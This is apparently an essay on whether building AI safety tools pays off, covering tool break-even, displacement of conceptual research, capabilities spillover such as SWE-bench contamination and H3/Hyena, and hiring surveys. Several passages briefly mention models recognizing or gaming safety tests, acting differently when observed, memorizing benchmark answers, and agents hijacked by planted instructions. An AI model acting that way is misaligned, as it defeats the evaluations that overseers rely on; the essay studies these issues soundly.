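A tool with 8 users takes a little over two and a half years to break even. With 20 users it takes seven months, and with 200 it takes less than three weeks. Real tools take longer because users arrive gradually, and Apollo alone spent three months trying out Inspect. A popular tool can still be worth building if it doesn't last long. If the one with 200 users disappeared after a year, it would have a leverage of about 15, compared with 26 over three years. Over the same year, the one with 8 users would have returned less than 60% of what was put into it.

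When a tool is discontinued, its users lose time switching to another. If 200 people each spend two weeks switching, they lose almost 9 person-years, equal to about five months of the tool's benefit. METR reduced this loss by leaving Vivaria available while directing new projects elsewhere, and TransformerLens's compatibility layer also reduced it.

SAE Lens is harder to judge. DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025, so the method was in favour for only about two years after Bloom's 2023 grant. The library took little enough work and had enough users to have saved many times the hours spent on it. But an hour saved is worth less if the method disappoints, and the library's ease of use may have led more people to adopt the method than its results justified. Still, researchers had to try the method to learn that it disappointed, and shared code should have helped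 them find out faster.

A tool can have lasting value that its user count doesn't measure. METR's tasks are still in use without Vivaria, and a three-year-old ethics benchmark was put to new use in Inspect. DeepMind's comparison could serve as a test for future sparse autoencoders. The 2026 rewrite of TransformerLens kept Garcon's idea of naming every activation, though many of the names changed.

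Researchers' skills also carry over when methods change. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy had both worked with TransformerLens before they joined DeepMind's interpretability team and took part in the study that led the team to turn away from sparse autoencoders. They knew how to read and edit a model's activations, which is as necessary for linear probes as for autoencoders.

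## Whether tool-building displaces conceptual work

The worry is that safety tooling displaces conceptual research by drawing away people, money or attention. Someone who builds a tool might otherwise have helped work out what would make an AI system safe, and perhaps nobody else did that work.

### People, money and attention

Tool-building displaces people from conceptual work only if they would otherwise have done it. To test this, someone could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant to build a tool with applicants who narrowly missed one, and see what the second group did instead. Without such a comparison, the only evidence is individual cases, which mostly suggest that the builders would not have done conceptual work. Meyer and Larson, who maintained TransformerLens, were professional software engineers. Nanda was a researcher who ran experiments, so writing the library probably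 took time from interpretability experiments rather than from developing a theory of deception. These cases don't show whether some students might have become theorists if they hadn't started with a tool.

Whether tooling takes money from conceptual work depends on what each funder would have paid for instead. The US National Science Foundation would almost certainly not have spent its $9 million for NDIF on conceptual alignment research. A donor who gives $10,000 to a programmer might well have given it to a theorist, and the proposals that donor turned down would help show this. Whether tooling takes prestige from conceptual work is harder to measure. The best evidence would be cases where an employer hired someone with a popular library over someone with equally good theoretical papers.

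Tools could also draw attention to questions that are easy to test, even if nobody changed jobs and no funder changed its budget. The right evidence would compare how topics changed in a field that got a tool with how they changed in a similar field that didn't. The mouse study did roughly this and found that research spread into new subjects, the opposite of what critics of tooling fear. In AI safety, the best candidate for a shift toward easily tested questions is the pull toward small models, though the tools were probably only part of the cause. Such a shift still seems the most plausible form of displacement, because it needs only a small change in what many researchers find convenient.

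### Wentworth's objection

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against most attempts to build AI tools for alignment research, such as programs that suggest ideas or help with code. Wentworth thought such tools could plausibly double the speed of research and might, optimistically, speed it up by a factor of 5 to 10. But most of the people who planned to build them, Wentworth objected, didn't know enough about the research.

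Wentworth compares people who build tools for alignment research to the founders of a startup that makes products for laboratory biologists. If none of the founders has much experience of laboratory work, Wentworth guesses that their chance of making a really useful product falls by a factor of about ten even if they carefully study what users need, and by a factor of 100 or 1,000 if they don't. The company might still make money, for example by selling to managers who never use the product themselves.

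Builders without this experience tend to solve the wrong problem. Wentworth could code an experiment in hours or days, but took weeks or months to work out which experiment would be useful. If coding takes two working days and the thinking takes six weeks, a tool that did all the coding instantly would make the project only about 7% faster. Proof-checking software is similarly limited. It can show that a mathematical definition doesn't lead to the desired theorem, but not how close the definition is to a good one, and finding good definitions was most of Wentworth's work.

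Wentworth also thought that people often turn to tools to avoid working on the hard problems, and so never acquire the knowledge they need. This is an impression of other people's motives, which would matter little if their tools worked. Wentworth advised doing alignment research until one has made some progress, then building for one person or a handful of people and learning quickly from their reactions. Wentworth would first try tools that display what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a running example or the most important constraints.

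The objection applies much less to the tools with the best records. Nanda had used Garcon at Anthropic before writing TransformerLens, and Inspect's developers work alongside people who test models every day. Wentworth was also thinking of the hardest conceptual problems, where coding takes little of a researcher's time. The same tool would affect a much larger share of the work for someone who runs evaluations all week.

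### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter thought a factor of ten was too much, and guessed that inexperienced builders are 30% to 80% less likely to succeed. They pointed to products such as Excel and Google Scholar, which help many fields although their makers can't have known all of them well. But they couldn't think of any product that had tripled the speed of research, and suggested testing proposed examples by asking whether you would rather work three hours a day with the tool or nine without it.

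The number of users a successful tool needs depends heavily on which factor is right. In the break-even example, a builder whose tools find users one time in four needs about 17 users for the successful tool to make up for the failures. By Wentworth's estimate, an inexperienced builder would succeed one time in 40 and need about 126 users, while by the commenter's estimate the builder would need between 22 and 65. A specialized interpretability tool might reach 22 serious users but is unlikely to reach 126. These figures assume that the years spent on failed tools would have gone into useful research, so they overstate the number of users needed when the builder would have made a poor researcher.

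Another commenter, who was already building such tools, mostly agreed with Wentworth. This commenter had taken six months off from building tools to do research in a training programme, thought even that was too short, and planned to keep doing both so that the tools would always have at least one user. The commenter also proposed working backward by imagining how somebody might eventually solve alignment, identifying the most important steps, and building tools for them.

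This plan would at least stop people from building whatever is easiest. Its weakness is that researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, so choosing the steps is conceptual work. A builder who chooses badly will end up with a well-made tool for the wrong problem. The plan is safer when several possible solutions share a step. For example, almost any solution would require finding out whether a model is hiding something.

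Some tools could help conceptual researchers directly. A third commenter recalled that the developers of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under severe uncertainty, had derived results that mathematicians already knew from another field. A program that found the existing mathematics could have saved them that work. Someone else replied that infra-Bayesianism was considerably more general than the existing mathematics, but agreed that such a program would be very useful.

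A contributor to *A minimal viable product for alignment* considers getting good alignment research out of early AI systems comparably important to doing the research oneself. The contributor still sees a good reason for people to do alignment research, because if it is the most important task to automate, working hard on it is a great way to learn how to automate it. This is close to Wentworth's advice, although the contributor is much more optimistic about the tools.

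### The case from the philosophy of science

Wentworth's argument assumes that a builder needs to understand the problem first. Several philosophers and historians of science have argued that people often build instruments before they understand the problem. Galison (1988) writes in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* that earlier philosophers disagreed about whether observation or theory was the foundation of science, but agreed that one of them had to be.

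The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experiment has a life of its own. His best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts, is the microscope. Biologists kept trusting what they saw through it even after the physicist Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how it worked. One reason was that they could intervene, by staining a cell or injecting fluid into it, and see the change they expected. Another was that microscopes working on quite different physical principles showed the same small dots in cells. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false image.

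The historian Peter Galison, in *Trading Zone*, describes instrument-makers as a distinct community within physics, with their own journals and conferences. Universities increasingly award doctorates for work on instruments. Physicists rarely move between instrument-making, experiment and theory, and they discourage such moves. The communities also change at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra much as before. The groups cooperate in what Galison calls a trading zone, where they can agree on how to exchange predictions and results while disagreeing about what these mean.

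If AI safety worked like this, displacement would be small, because most builders would never have become theorists. But the field is young, and people still move easily between building tools and doing research. Galison's account also gives no reason to put instruments ahead of theory. He disagrees with Hacking about this because he thinks theorists are as tightly constrained as experimenters. Theorists came to accept black holes, for instance, because almost no change to their theories of matter would get rid of them. In *Image and Logic*, he also describes how large instruments distanced physicists from the science that had drawn them into experimenting.

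In *Thing Knowledge*, the philosopher Davis Baird goes further than either, arguing that instruments are themselves a form of scientific knowledge, alongside theories. An example from his earlier article, Baird (2002), is almost a direct counterexample to Wentworth. Thomas Davenport was a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism. After seeing a demonstration of an electromagnet, he built an electric motor that could power a printing press, and patented it in 1837. He did know metal and wire very well, though, so he had some relevant experience even without the theory.

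### Faraday's motor

Michael Faraday's motor of 1821 is Baird's main example of an instrument that came before an agreed theory. A year earlier, the Danish scientist Hans Christian Ørsted had announced that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and researchers across Europe were trying to explain it. An editor asked Faraday to review what they had published, and he decided to repeat their experiments as he went.

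On 3 and 4 September, Faraday fixed a magnet upright in a bowl of mercury and hung a wire so that its lower end dipped into the liquid. When he connected a battery, current ran through the wire and the mercury, and the wire circled the magnet for as long as the current flowed. According to Dunn's *A small revolution*, he was sending portable versions to other investigators by November. They could see the effect without needing Faraday's skill, and they could build on it. Within about six months, the mathematician Peter Barlow had made a version with a spinning star-shaped wheel.

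*Frank James on Davy, Faraday, and electro-magnetic rotations* describes a major row in 1822 and 1823 between Faraday and the French physicist André-Marie Ampère, who favoured a mathematical approach. Nobody disputed that the wire in Faraday's rotation experiment went round, but the two men disagreed about why. The argument helped to set Faraday on the path to his theory of fields, which he could formulate only after another discovery in 1845. He made that discovery with a piece of glass from an earlier project to improve lenses, which he had considered a complete waste of his time.

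Some ideas did come before the motor, however. Humphry Davy, Faraday's former superior, claimed that another chemist, William Hyde Wollaston, had suggested the rotation first and failed to produce it only because of an accident with the apparatus. Leaving the concepts until later can also mean missing a discovery. In 1822 Ampère observed electromagnetic induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field, but the dispute with Faraday kept him from realizing what he had seen. Faraday discovered it nine years later, and Ampère failed to convince anyone that he deserved the credit.

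### How far the analogy holds

Faraday's colleagues could see the motion they wanted to explain. Safety researchers can rarely observe what they care about so directly. Everyone may agree that a model told the truth in 95% of test conversations, but researchers want to know whether it would tell the truth when lying could do serious harm, and nobody can safely set up that situation and watch.

Baird holds that an instrument carries knowledge when it successfully performs a function, by which he mainly means reliably producing the right output for each input. This works well for a thermometer, but a safety test could be just as reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as how good a model is at recognizing tests. Pitt (2005), in a largely admiring review of Baird's book, objects that people are needed to recognize a reading as a measurement of something. In AI safety, most of the difficulty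 lies in working out what a reading measures.

Hacking's reasons for trusting microscopes do have equivalents, though. Researchers can intervene by planting a hidden objective for auditors to find, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did. They can also compare a model's behaviour with its internal activity, somewhat like using two different kinds of microscope. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and a model, unlike a cell, may behave differently because someone is looking at it.

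An instrument's design can also exclude the most important result. Physicists once built a detector to study collisions that produce a particle called a muon, and set it to record an event only when a muon appeared. Some theories also predicted neutral currents, which are events that produce no muon. The original detector would have missed all of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The experimenters changed the setting only after they heard how important neutral currents were to theory. This case is the best historical support for the worry about attention, and it suggests that the remedy is to give theorists a say in what the instrument records.

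Builders of safety tools make many conceptual choices for their users. Petri's default scoring dimensions, for example, determine what most of its users look for. *Encapsulating Knowledge* describes a similar change in chemistry, where a new kind of spectrometer automated judgements that had required a skilled operator. This made the operators faster but gave them less reason to learn the skill. A researcher who has never had to decide what counts as deception may not notice when a tool's definition is poor.

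### Whether cheap experiments make conceptual work the bottleneck

Suppose half the time on a project goes to running experiments and half to deciding what to test and what the results mean. If tools make the experiments ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.82 times as fast, and thinking takes up 91% of the shortened project. Doubling the speed of the experiments again would raise the overall speedup only to 1.90, while doubling the speed of the thinking would raise it to 3.33. Better tools therefore increase the gains from conceptual work and reduce the gains from building another tool.

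Faster experiments might still help indirectly by exposing bad ideas sooner. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this may not work well enough in alignment. They work at the AI Security Institute, which also develops Inspect, so they are unlikely to oppose tooling. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as writing experiment code, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. The most troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's real aims, combining many results into an overall judgement of safety, and choosing which lines of research to pursue.

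Their historical example is the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley and then Einstein's theory of relativity. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because people keep testing ideas, but in alignment, an overconfident judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

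Bowkis and colleagues also ask what happens if ten papers all suggest that a model is safe, but share an assumption that nobody has checked. Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Say that the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. Now say there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers therefore show nothing. The probability of danger is then

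0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about 50 times as high. A hundred more experiments with the same assumption would leave it at about 5%. Only work on the assumption itself could bring it down much further.

So when experiments are easy to run, conceptual work probably does become the bottleneck, at least for judging whether a powerful system is safe. The argument is weaker for finding and fixing faults in present models, since Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can often catch these faults easily. Some work on assumptions is also experimental, as it was for the aether, and those experiments need instruments.

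Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation. He would start with the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, have AI systems do a huge amount of it, and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Bowkis and colleagues think there is still no reliable way to get from easily checked work to the rest. They propose, among other things, taking the notes, code and meeting records from finished research projects and measuring how well an AI agent continues the work compared with people. Somebody would have to build that test, which would be a tool for conceptual work.

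### One programmer and one theorist

Even if conceptual work is the bottleneck, that doesn't mean everyone should do it. A field might need one tool and the solution to one conceptual problem, and have two people who could work on either.

| | Time to build the tool | Time to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 6 months | 12 months |
| Programmer | 9 months | 36 months |

The theorist is faster at both building the tool and solving the problem. But if the theorist builds the tool and leaves the problem to the programmer, the problem takes three years. If they swap, both jobs are done within a year. Building the tool takes the theorist half as long as solving the problem, but it takes the programmer only a quarter as long. The programmer therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in building the tool, and should build it.

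Wentworth's objection complicates this, because the programmer may build the wrong thing without the theorist's help. The theorist would need 18 months to do both jobs alone, so sharing the work saves the theorist time if advising the programmer takes less than six months. Advising one day a week for the nine months of building would take about 1.8 months. Wentworth doubts that this would be enough, and thinks a startup's expert has to be a real cofounder. In 2023, only a few dozen people at most had more than a couple of years' experience with the hard problems of alignment. But even if advising took half of the theorist's time, it would total 4.5 months, which is still less than six.

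Comparative advantage therefore determines who should build a tool when both jobs are worth doing, a capable programmer is available, and the programmer doesn't need most of the theorist's time. Whether the tool is worth building is a separate question. A theorist without a programmer has to weigh six months of conceptual work against the tool's value to other people, and with enough users the tool could easily be worth more.

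Hiring a programmer from commercial software displaces conceptual work if the same salary could have paid for another theorist. That depends on how many good theorists are looking for work, and surveys of hiring needs give some idea of the number.

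## Whether safety tools speed up capabilities research

A safety tool can do harm even if it displaces no other research, because people who want to make models more capable can use it too. Capabilities spillover is the accidental help that safety work gives to capabilities research. Developers may train a model on a safety test, use an evaluation framework to compare new designs, or use an insight into how models work to build a better one. An assistant built for safety researchers could also help capabilities researchers.

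### Tests that become targets

The coding test SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. OpenAI tracks catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework, including the risk that models could act autonomously, so it wanted to know how well they could write software unaided. An outside benchmark, SWE-bench, already gave models real bug reports from 12 open-source projects and ran hidden tests on their fixes. But OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 tasks, rejected 68%, and published a set of 500. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

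Companies soon began reporting scores on the new version whenever they released a leading model. By February 2026 the test had stopped being useful, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI examined models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of some tasks, or the human-written fixes, from memory. The models had probably learned these from public code, which many companies use for training, so the companies may not have trained on the test deliberately.

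It is hard to say how much this helped capabilities research. SWE-bench was already popular, and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding. OpenAI added a cleaner measure, which presumably made it easier to tell what changes worked. The memorized answers mostly hurt safety researchers, who lost a way to measure models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

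Researchers have trained models on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions included in Inspect Evals. *ML-Agent* (2025) trained an agent on nine tasks, five of them from MLE-bench, and tested it on ten others. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 MLE-bench tasks. On eight of them, it outperformed much larger models that were only prompted. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) offers 150 training tasks of this kind, partly because MLE-bench had no interactive environment for training.

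ML-Agent is plainly capabilities research, and it improves an ability that safety evaluators watch closely. But MLE-bench tests ordinary engineering skill, and developers could have used other benchmarks instead, as ML-Agent did for four of its training tasks.

Training on tests of bad behaviour can serve safety rather than capabilities. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) uses AgentDojo, which checks whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, and AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent carries out harmful requests. The researchers trained on some of the tasks and kept the rest for testing. The worst likely outcome is that the model learns to pass the tests without behaving better elsewhere, which would be bad for safety but wouldn't make the model more capable.

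### Evaluation frameworks in capabilities work

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs models on hundreds of benchmarks in a uniform way. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a paper by its developers, presents it as a way to make results reproducible and comparable. The harness is therefore a general research tool rather than a safety tool, but it does much the same job as Inspect for simple tests, and looking at who uses it shows who benefits when such a tool is free.

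Many users of EleutherAI's evaluation harness work on capabilities. The group's *A framework for evaluating language models* lists NVIDIA, Cohere and Mosaic ML among dozens of organisations that use the harness internally. The harness also ran the tests behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, according to the software vendor Future AGI.

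*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) used the harness to check a new training algorithm, *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) used it to check a change to recurrent models, and *DeepLoop* (2026) used it to check a model that reuses its layers. DeepLoop had already predicted text better than its rival during training, and researchers used the harness to test whether the advantage carried over to other tasks. With seven passes through the layers, DeepLoop outperformed its rival on seven of the eight tasks.

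The harness probably saved these projects little time. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* describes its own harness results as a "targeted sanity check", and in such projects the test comes after most of the work. If evaluation takes 5% of a project and the harness makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.05 times as fast. A safety team that spends half its time on evaluation would work 1.82 times as fast with the same tool. These shares are invented, and a company that evaluates a model every day to decide what to change next would gain more than 5%. Still, a framework can help safety teams more per person than capabilities teams, even if most of its users work on capabilities.

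Some newer frameworks serve both groups by design. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which extends Inspect's approach to physical robots, explicitly supports safety and capability tests.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Interpretability research can also suggest better model designs. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore requires about four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to its length. In 2022 they were noticeably worse at language than Transformers.

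*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated what state space models lacked. It drew on work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic on induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that continue earlier patterns. Olsson's team had argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Her team presumably used the safety tool Garcon, as Anthropic did for nearly all its interpretability research, so the tool may have contributed indirectly to a capabilities paper.

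Fu and colleagues turned the idea into two small tests. In the induction task, a model reads a string of symbols that ends with a special marker seen earlier in the string, and must output the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must output "2". The table shows how small versions of each model did on these tasks, and how well larger versions predicted web text, measured by perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better).

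| Model | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 is the layer they designed to fix the weakness. In simplified form, it calculates

output = *Q* × long memory(short memory(*K*) × *V*),

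where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input. The short memory still holds "a" when the model reads "2". Multiplying the two lets the layer store the "2" only if it followed an "a", and the long memory keeps it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* releases the stored "2". H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points of perplexity between the better of the older state space models and the Transformer.

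Interpretability therefore contributed mainly by giving Fu and colleagues a reason to think that recall was the missing ability. The multiplications came from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less computation, and the memories came from earlier state space models. The faster training came from a separate algorithm for running the calculation on graphics processors.

Even the diagnosis had other sources, since *Zoology* (2023) traces work on associative recall in neural networks back to 1969 and similar synthetic tests to 2014. The two tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but had lower (better) perplexity. When the researchers added two ordinary attention layers to each model, H3's perplexity lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2.

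In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalized H3 and credited interpretability more directly. They used recall and induction tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to help choose which properties of attention to imitate, and added harder versions of their own. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a Transformer while using 20% less computation. Some people worked on both H3 and Hyena, so the two are not independent cases.

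Alignment researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum discussion of the state space model H3, one participant knew of no real capabilities advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Another thought interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and considered the field harmful on balance. The first participant's claim may no longer hold, because work on state space models has continued. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, for example, studies Mamba-2, a later state space model.

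The broader claim that studying models leads to better ones is easier to defend. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention with many fundamental improvements. Potts adds that much of this study may have been ad hoc, unlike the structured analysis most prominent in interpretability research. Engineers may well have reached many of these improvements without software libraries built by safety researchers.

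### Assistants that help any researcher

In *Take 2*, Charlie Steiner argues that building AI tools to help alignment research is a legitimate but dual-use strategy. Steiner had long assumed that working on alignment directly would be faster, but came to think that literature search, code assistants and better autocomplete could transform intellectual work, and that some people should make sure alignment research benefits. But everyone else wants these tools too, and advancing the state of the art means everyone gets them sooner, even if the builder keeps the model private. Steiner expected the tools to help engineering more than philosophy, speeding everything up and leaving people less time to react.

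*Take 2* gives no example of capabilities researchers adopting an assistant meant for safety work. At present, capabilities work seems to help safety research more than the reverse, since safety researchers rely on coding agents that companies built for the general market. A safety team that adapts such an agent to check interpretability experiments gives capabilities researchers very little they didn't already have. The argument is stronger against a team that trains a better research model from scratch.

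There is also a case for building safety-relevant AI tools first. AI may eventually automate both safety and capabilities research, and if progress is fast, building a safety tool a few months sooner could mean having it before the danger it addresses arises. Companies will build whatever sells, so outside effort adds most where there is little commercial demand. For example, a collection of alignment research with experts' comments on its mistakes would mainly help an alignment assistant, whereas a better training algorithm would help every kind of AI. This partly answers Steiner, but making such a collection requires someone to know what good alignment research looks like, and would be hard where experts disagree about that.

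### The relative-benefit test

Almost any useful tool helps capabilities researchers at least a little, so the test is whether it helps safety more than capabilities, relative to what each side already had. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) uses a similar comparison to decide what to publish.

Suppose safety researchers do *R* units of work a year and dangerous AI is *T* years away. A tool speeds up safety research by a fraction *a* and capabilities research by a fraction *b*. The safety work finished in time then changes from *RT* to

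*R*(1 + *a*) × *T* ÷ (1 + *b*),

which is an improvement whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, and each year a tool adds the equivalent of 20 people to safety and 100 to capabilities. Most of the benefit goes to capabilities, but the tool speeds up safety research by 2% (*a*) and capabilities research by only 0.33% (*b*), so safety researchers finish about 1.7% more work in time. The tool would do harm only if it added more than 600 people's work to capabilities.

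The test leaves out anything that takes a fixed amount of time, such as passing a law. If dangerous AI were five years away, this tool would bring it about six days closer. That is a small loss for one tool, but the losses from hundreds of tools could add up.

A single insight could also make *b* much larger than any framework does. Needing 20% less computation is like having 25% more of it, so if Hyena's saving had carried over to the largest models, it could have outweighed the benefits of many ordinary tools. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publishing decisions to have most of the impact, so five harmless releases are weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless. They also suspect that better interpretability tools will help safety and capabilities roughly in proportion. The spillover so far may be small only because the tools are still weak.

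A tool that gives safety and capabilities researchers the same insight may not help them equally. A participant in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while a field with no workable approach could gain a lot from finding one.

### Who gains from open release

Large companies can write their own tools, as Anthropic did with Garcon. Publishing a similar tool therefore gives them little, but it may give independent safety researchers something they couldn't have built. On this argument, open release helps safety research a lot and does little to speed up the companies closest to dangerous AI.

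EleutherAI's harness shows two weaknesses in the argument. Companies such as NVIDIA do use free tools internally, presumably to avoid maintaining their own, and small capabilities teams are outsiders too. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of language models built on a hobby budget. Its developers ran their own and rival models through the harness, after checking that their setup nearly reproduced the published averages for two known models (42.23 against 42.36 for one). Without a shared tool, a team that size would have struggled to make a fair comparison.

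A hobby model is no threat, since the models that beat the 500-million-parameter HobbyLM had trained on 7.5 to 900 times as much text. Small teams matter more when they find ideas that larger ones can adopt. H3, for example, came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo rather than a large AI company. So open release probably favours safety in most cases, but less than the argument about internal tools suggests.

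### How alignment researchers see the risk

Few alignment researchers seem to think that any risk of advancing capabilities is a reason to stop their work. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them in 2024, recruiting nearly all through the forum LessWrong. Respondents generally disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done," and with the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

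The first result is less striking than it sounds because almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Someone could reject the statement and still oppose a tool with a large spillover. The respondents were also concerned about AI progress in general, since roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing it. Berg and colleagues suspect that respondents thought capabilities were advancing too fast for alignment research to make much difference.

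The respondents also wrongly predicted that their community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. A builder who keeps a tool private for fear of disapproval may therefore be overestimating how much colleagues would disapprove.

### What builders can do

A builder worried about speeding up capabilities research can keep a tool within a trusted group. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Nate Soares favours a large interpretability community that shares results internally and promises not to use them for capabilities. Restricting access mainly disadvantages newcomers and people without connections. The tool also improves more slowly, because fewer people report bugs or add features.

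A commenter on the same post quotes 1a3orn, who makes this argument about interpretability libraries. Software gets better through thousands of small fixes by its users. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Six months in five years is a *b* of about 10% in the relative-benefit test, so the libraries would have to speed up safety research by more than 10% to pass. This seems possible for good libraries, and six months is a pessimistic guess for tools that have so far had little visible effect on capabilities.

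Hobbhahn and Chan propose a compromise in which researchers show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. This has fewer drawbacks than full secrecy, but someone has to judge the risk beforehand, which they admit is often hard.

People who build tests can publish the software and protect the questions. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and adding canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find a test in their training data and remove it, but don't help if a developer ignores them. Privately written questions are safer, but they are expensive, and outsiders can't easily check them for mistakes.

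Another option is to build features that mainly safety researchers want. Petri's scenarios for detecting deception, for example, are less useful than another coding benchmark for training a model to program better. But these features have a smaller audience, which usually means fewer contributors and less money for upkeep. Developers can also train against a safety test until it stops being informative, so they have to keep some tests out of training. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* holds out a third benchmark, ATBench, for this purpose.

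Builders can also choose a different project. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that if work is too dangerous to publish, it is often better not to do it. Nanda added that newcomers worry about this far too much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a capabilities advance. The same is probably true of a first library. Keeping the library private would do little to slow a large company, which could write its own, but it could stop a student from starting research.

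## How researchers and funders judge tooling, and how far they agree

A person deciding whether to build or fund a tool has to guess how many people will use it and what they would do without it. Guessing well takes research taste, the ability to tell in advance which research projects will be worthwhile. Interviews and surveys show what different groups think they need, and a recent experiment measured how often safety researchers agree about proposals. But none of these studies had people rank tools against other research, so the evidence about how researchers and funders judge tooling is indirect.

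### What organisations wanted to hire

In the first half of 2024, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other specialists about the kinds of people the field lacked. It sorted researchers into three types: "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "connectors", who have original ideas that link experiments to theory; and "amplifiers", who know enough about the research to manage it well.

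Most organisations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators first and machine learning engineers second. Those with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers even more than iterators. Few were looking for connectors, partly because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas. Many interviewees gave answers like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

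A backlog of experiments is a good reason to build tools, because a tool that halves the time per experiment clears the backlog as fast as doubling the staff would. But the interviewees were describing colleagues they wanted to hire, and a company team that needs an engineer for its own code may have little use for a public library.

One of Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought MATS had undervalued research engineers. The researcher wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper from the team, would have been impossible without engineers who solved hard infrastructure problems, although the team most needed managers at the time. MATS replied that a research engineer is a kind of iterator, and that running experiments that require building your own tools is probably great preparation for the job. They agreed that the engineering mattered and differed mainly over whether it deserved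 its own category.

The interviews also suggest that an organisation that decided against hiring a programmer would probably have spent the salary on another experimenter rather than another theorist. They don't give a count of theorists looking for work, but MATS found that connectors take a long time to develop and are nearly impossible to hire from outside the field, and that few organisations were trying.

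The field may still have needed more theorists. A commenter compared the question to asking companies how many chief executives they want. An established organisation already has a research plan, and the places where a new plan would help most may have nobody advertising a job. The interviews also took place before coding agents could do much of an iterator's work, and even then the interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later.

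### What researchers ask for

In March 2022, Jacques Thibodeau, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and two colleagues began asking alignment researchers how they worked and which AI tools would help them. Twenty-two replied. About half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, so the sample probably leaned towards theory. Respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and talking to colleagues.

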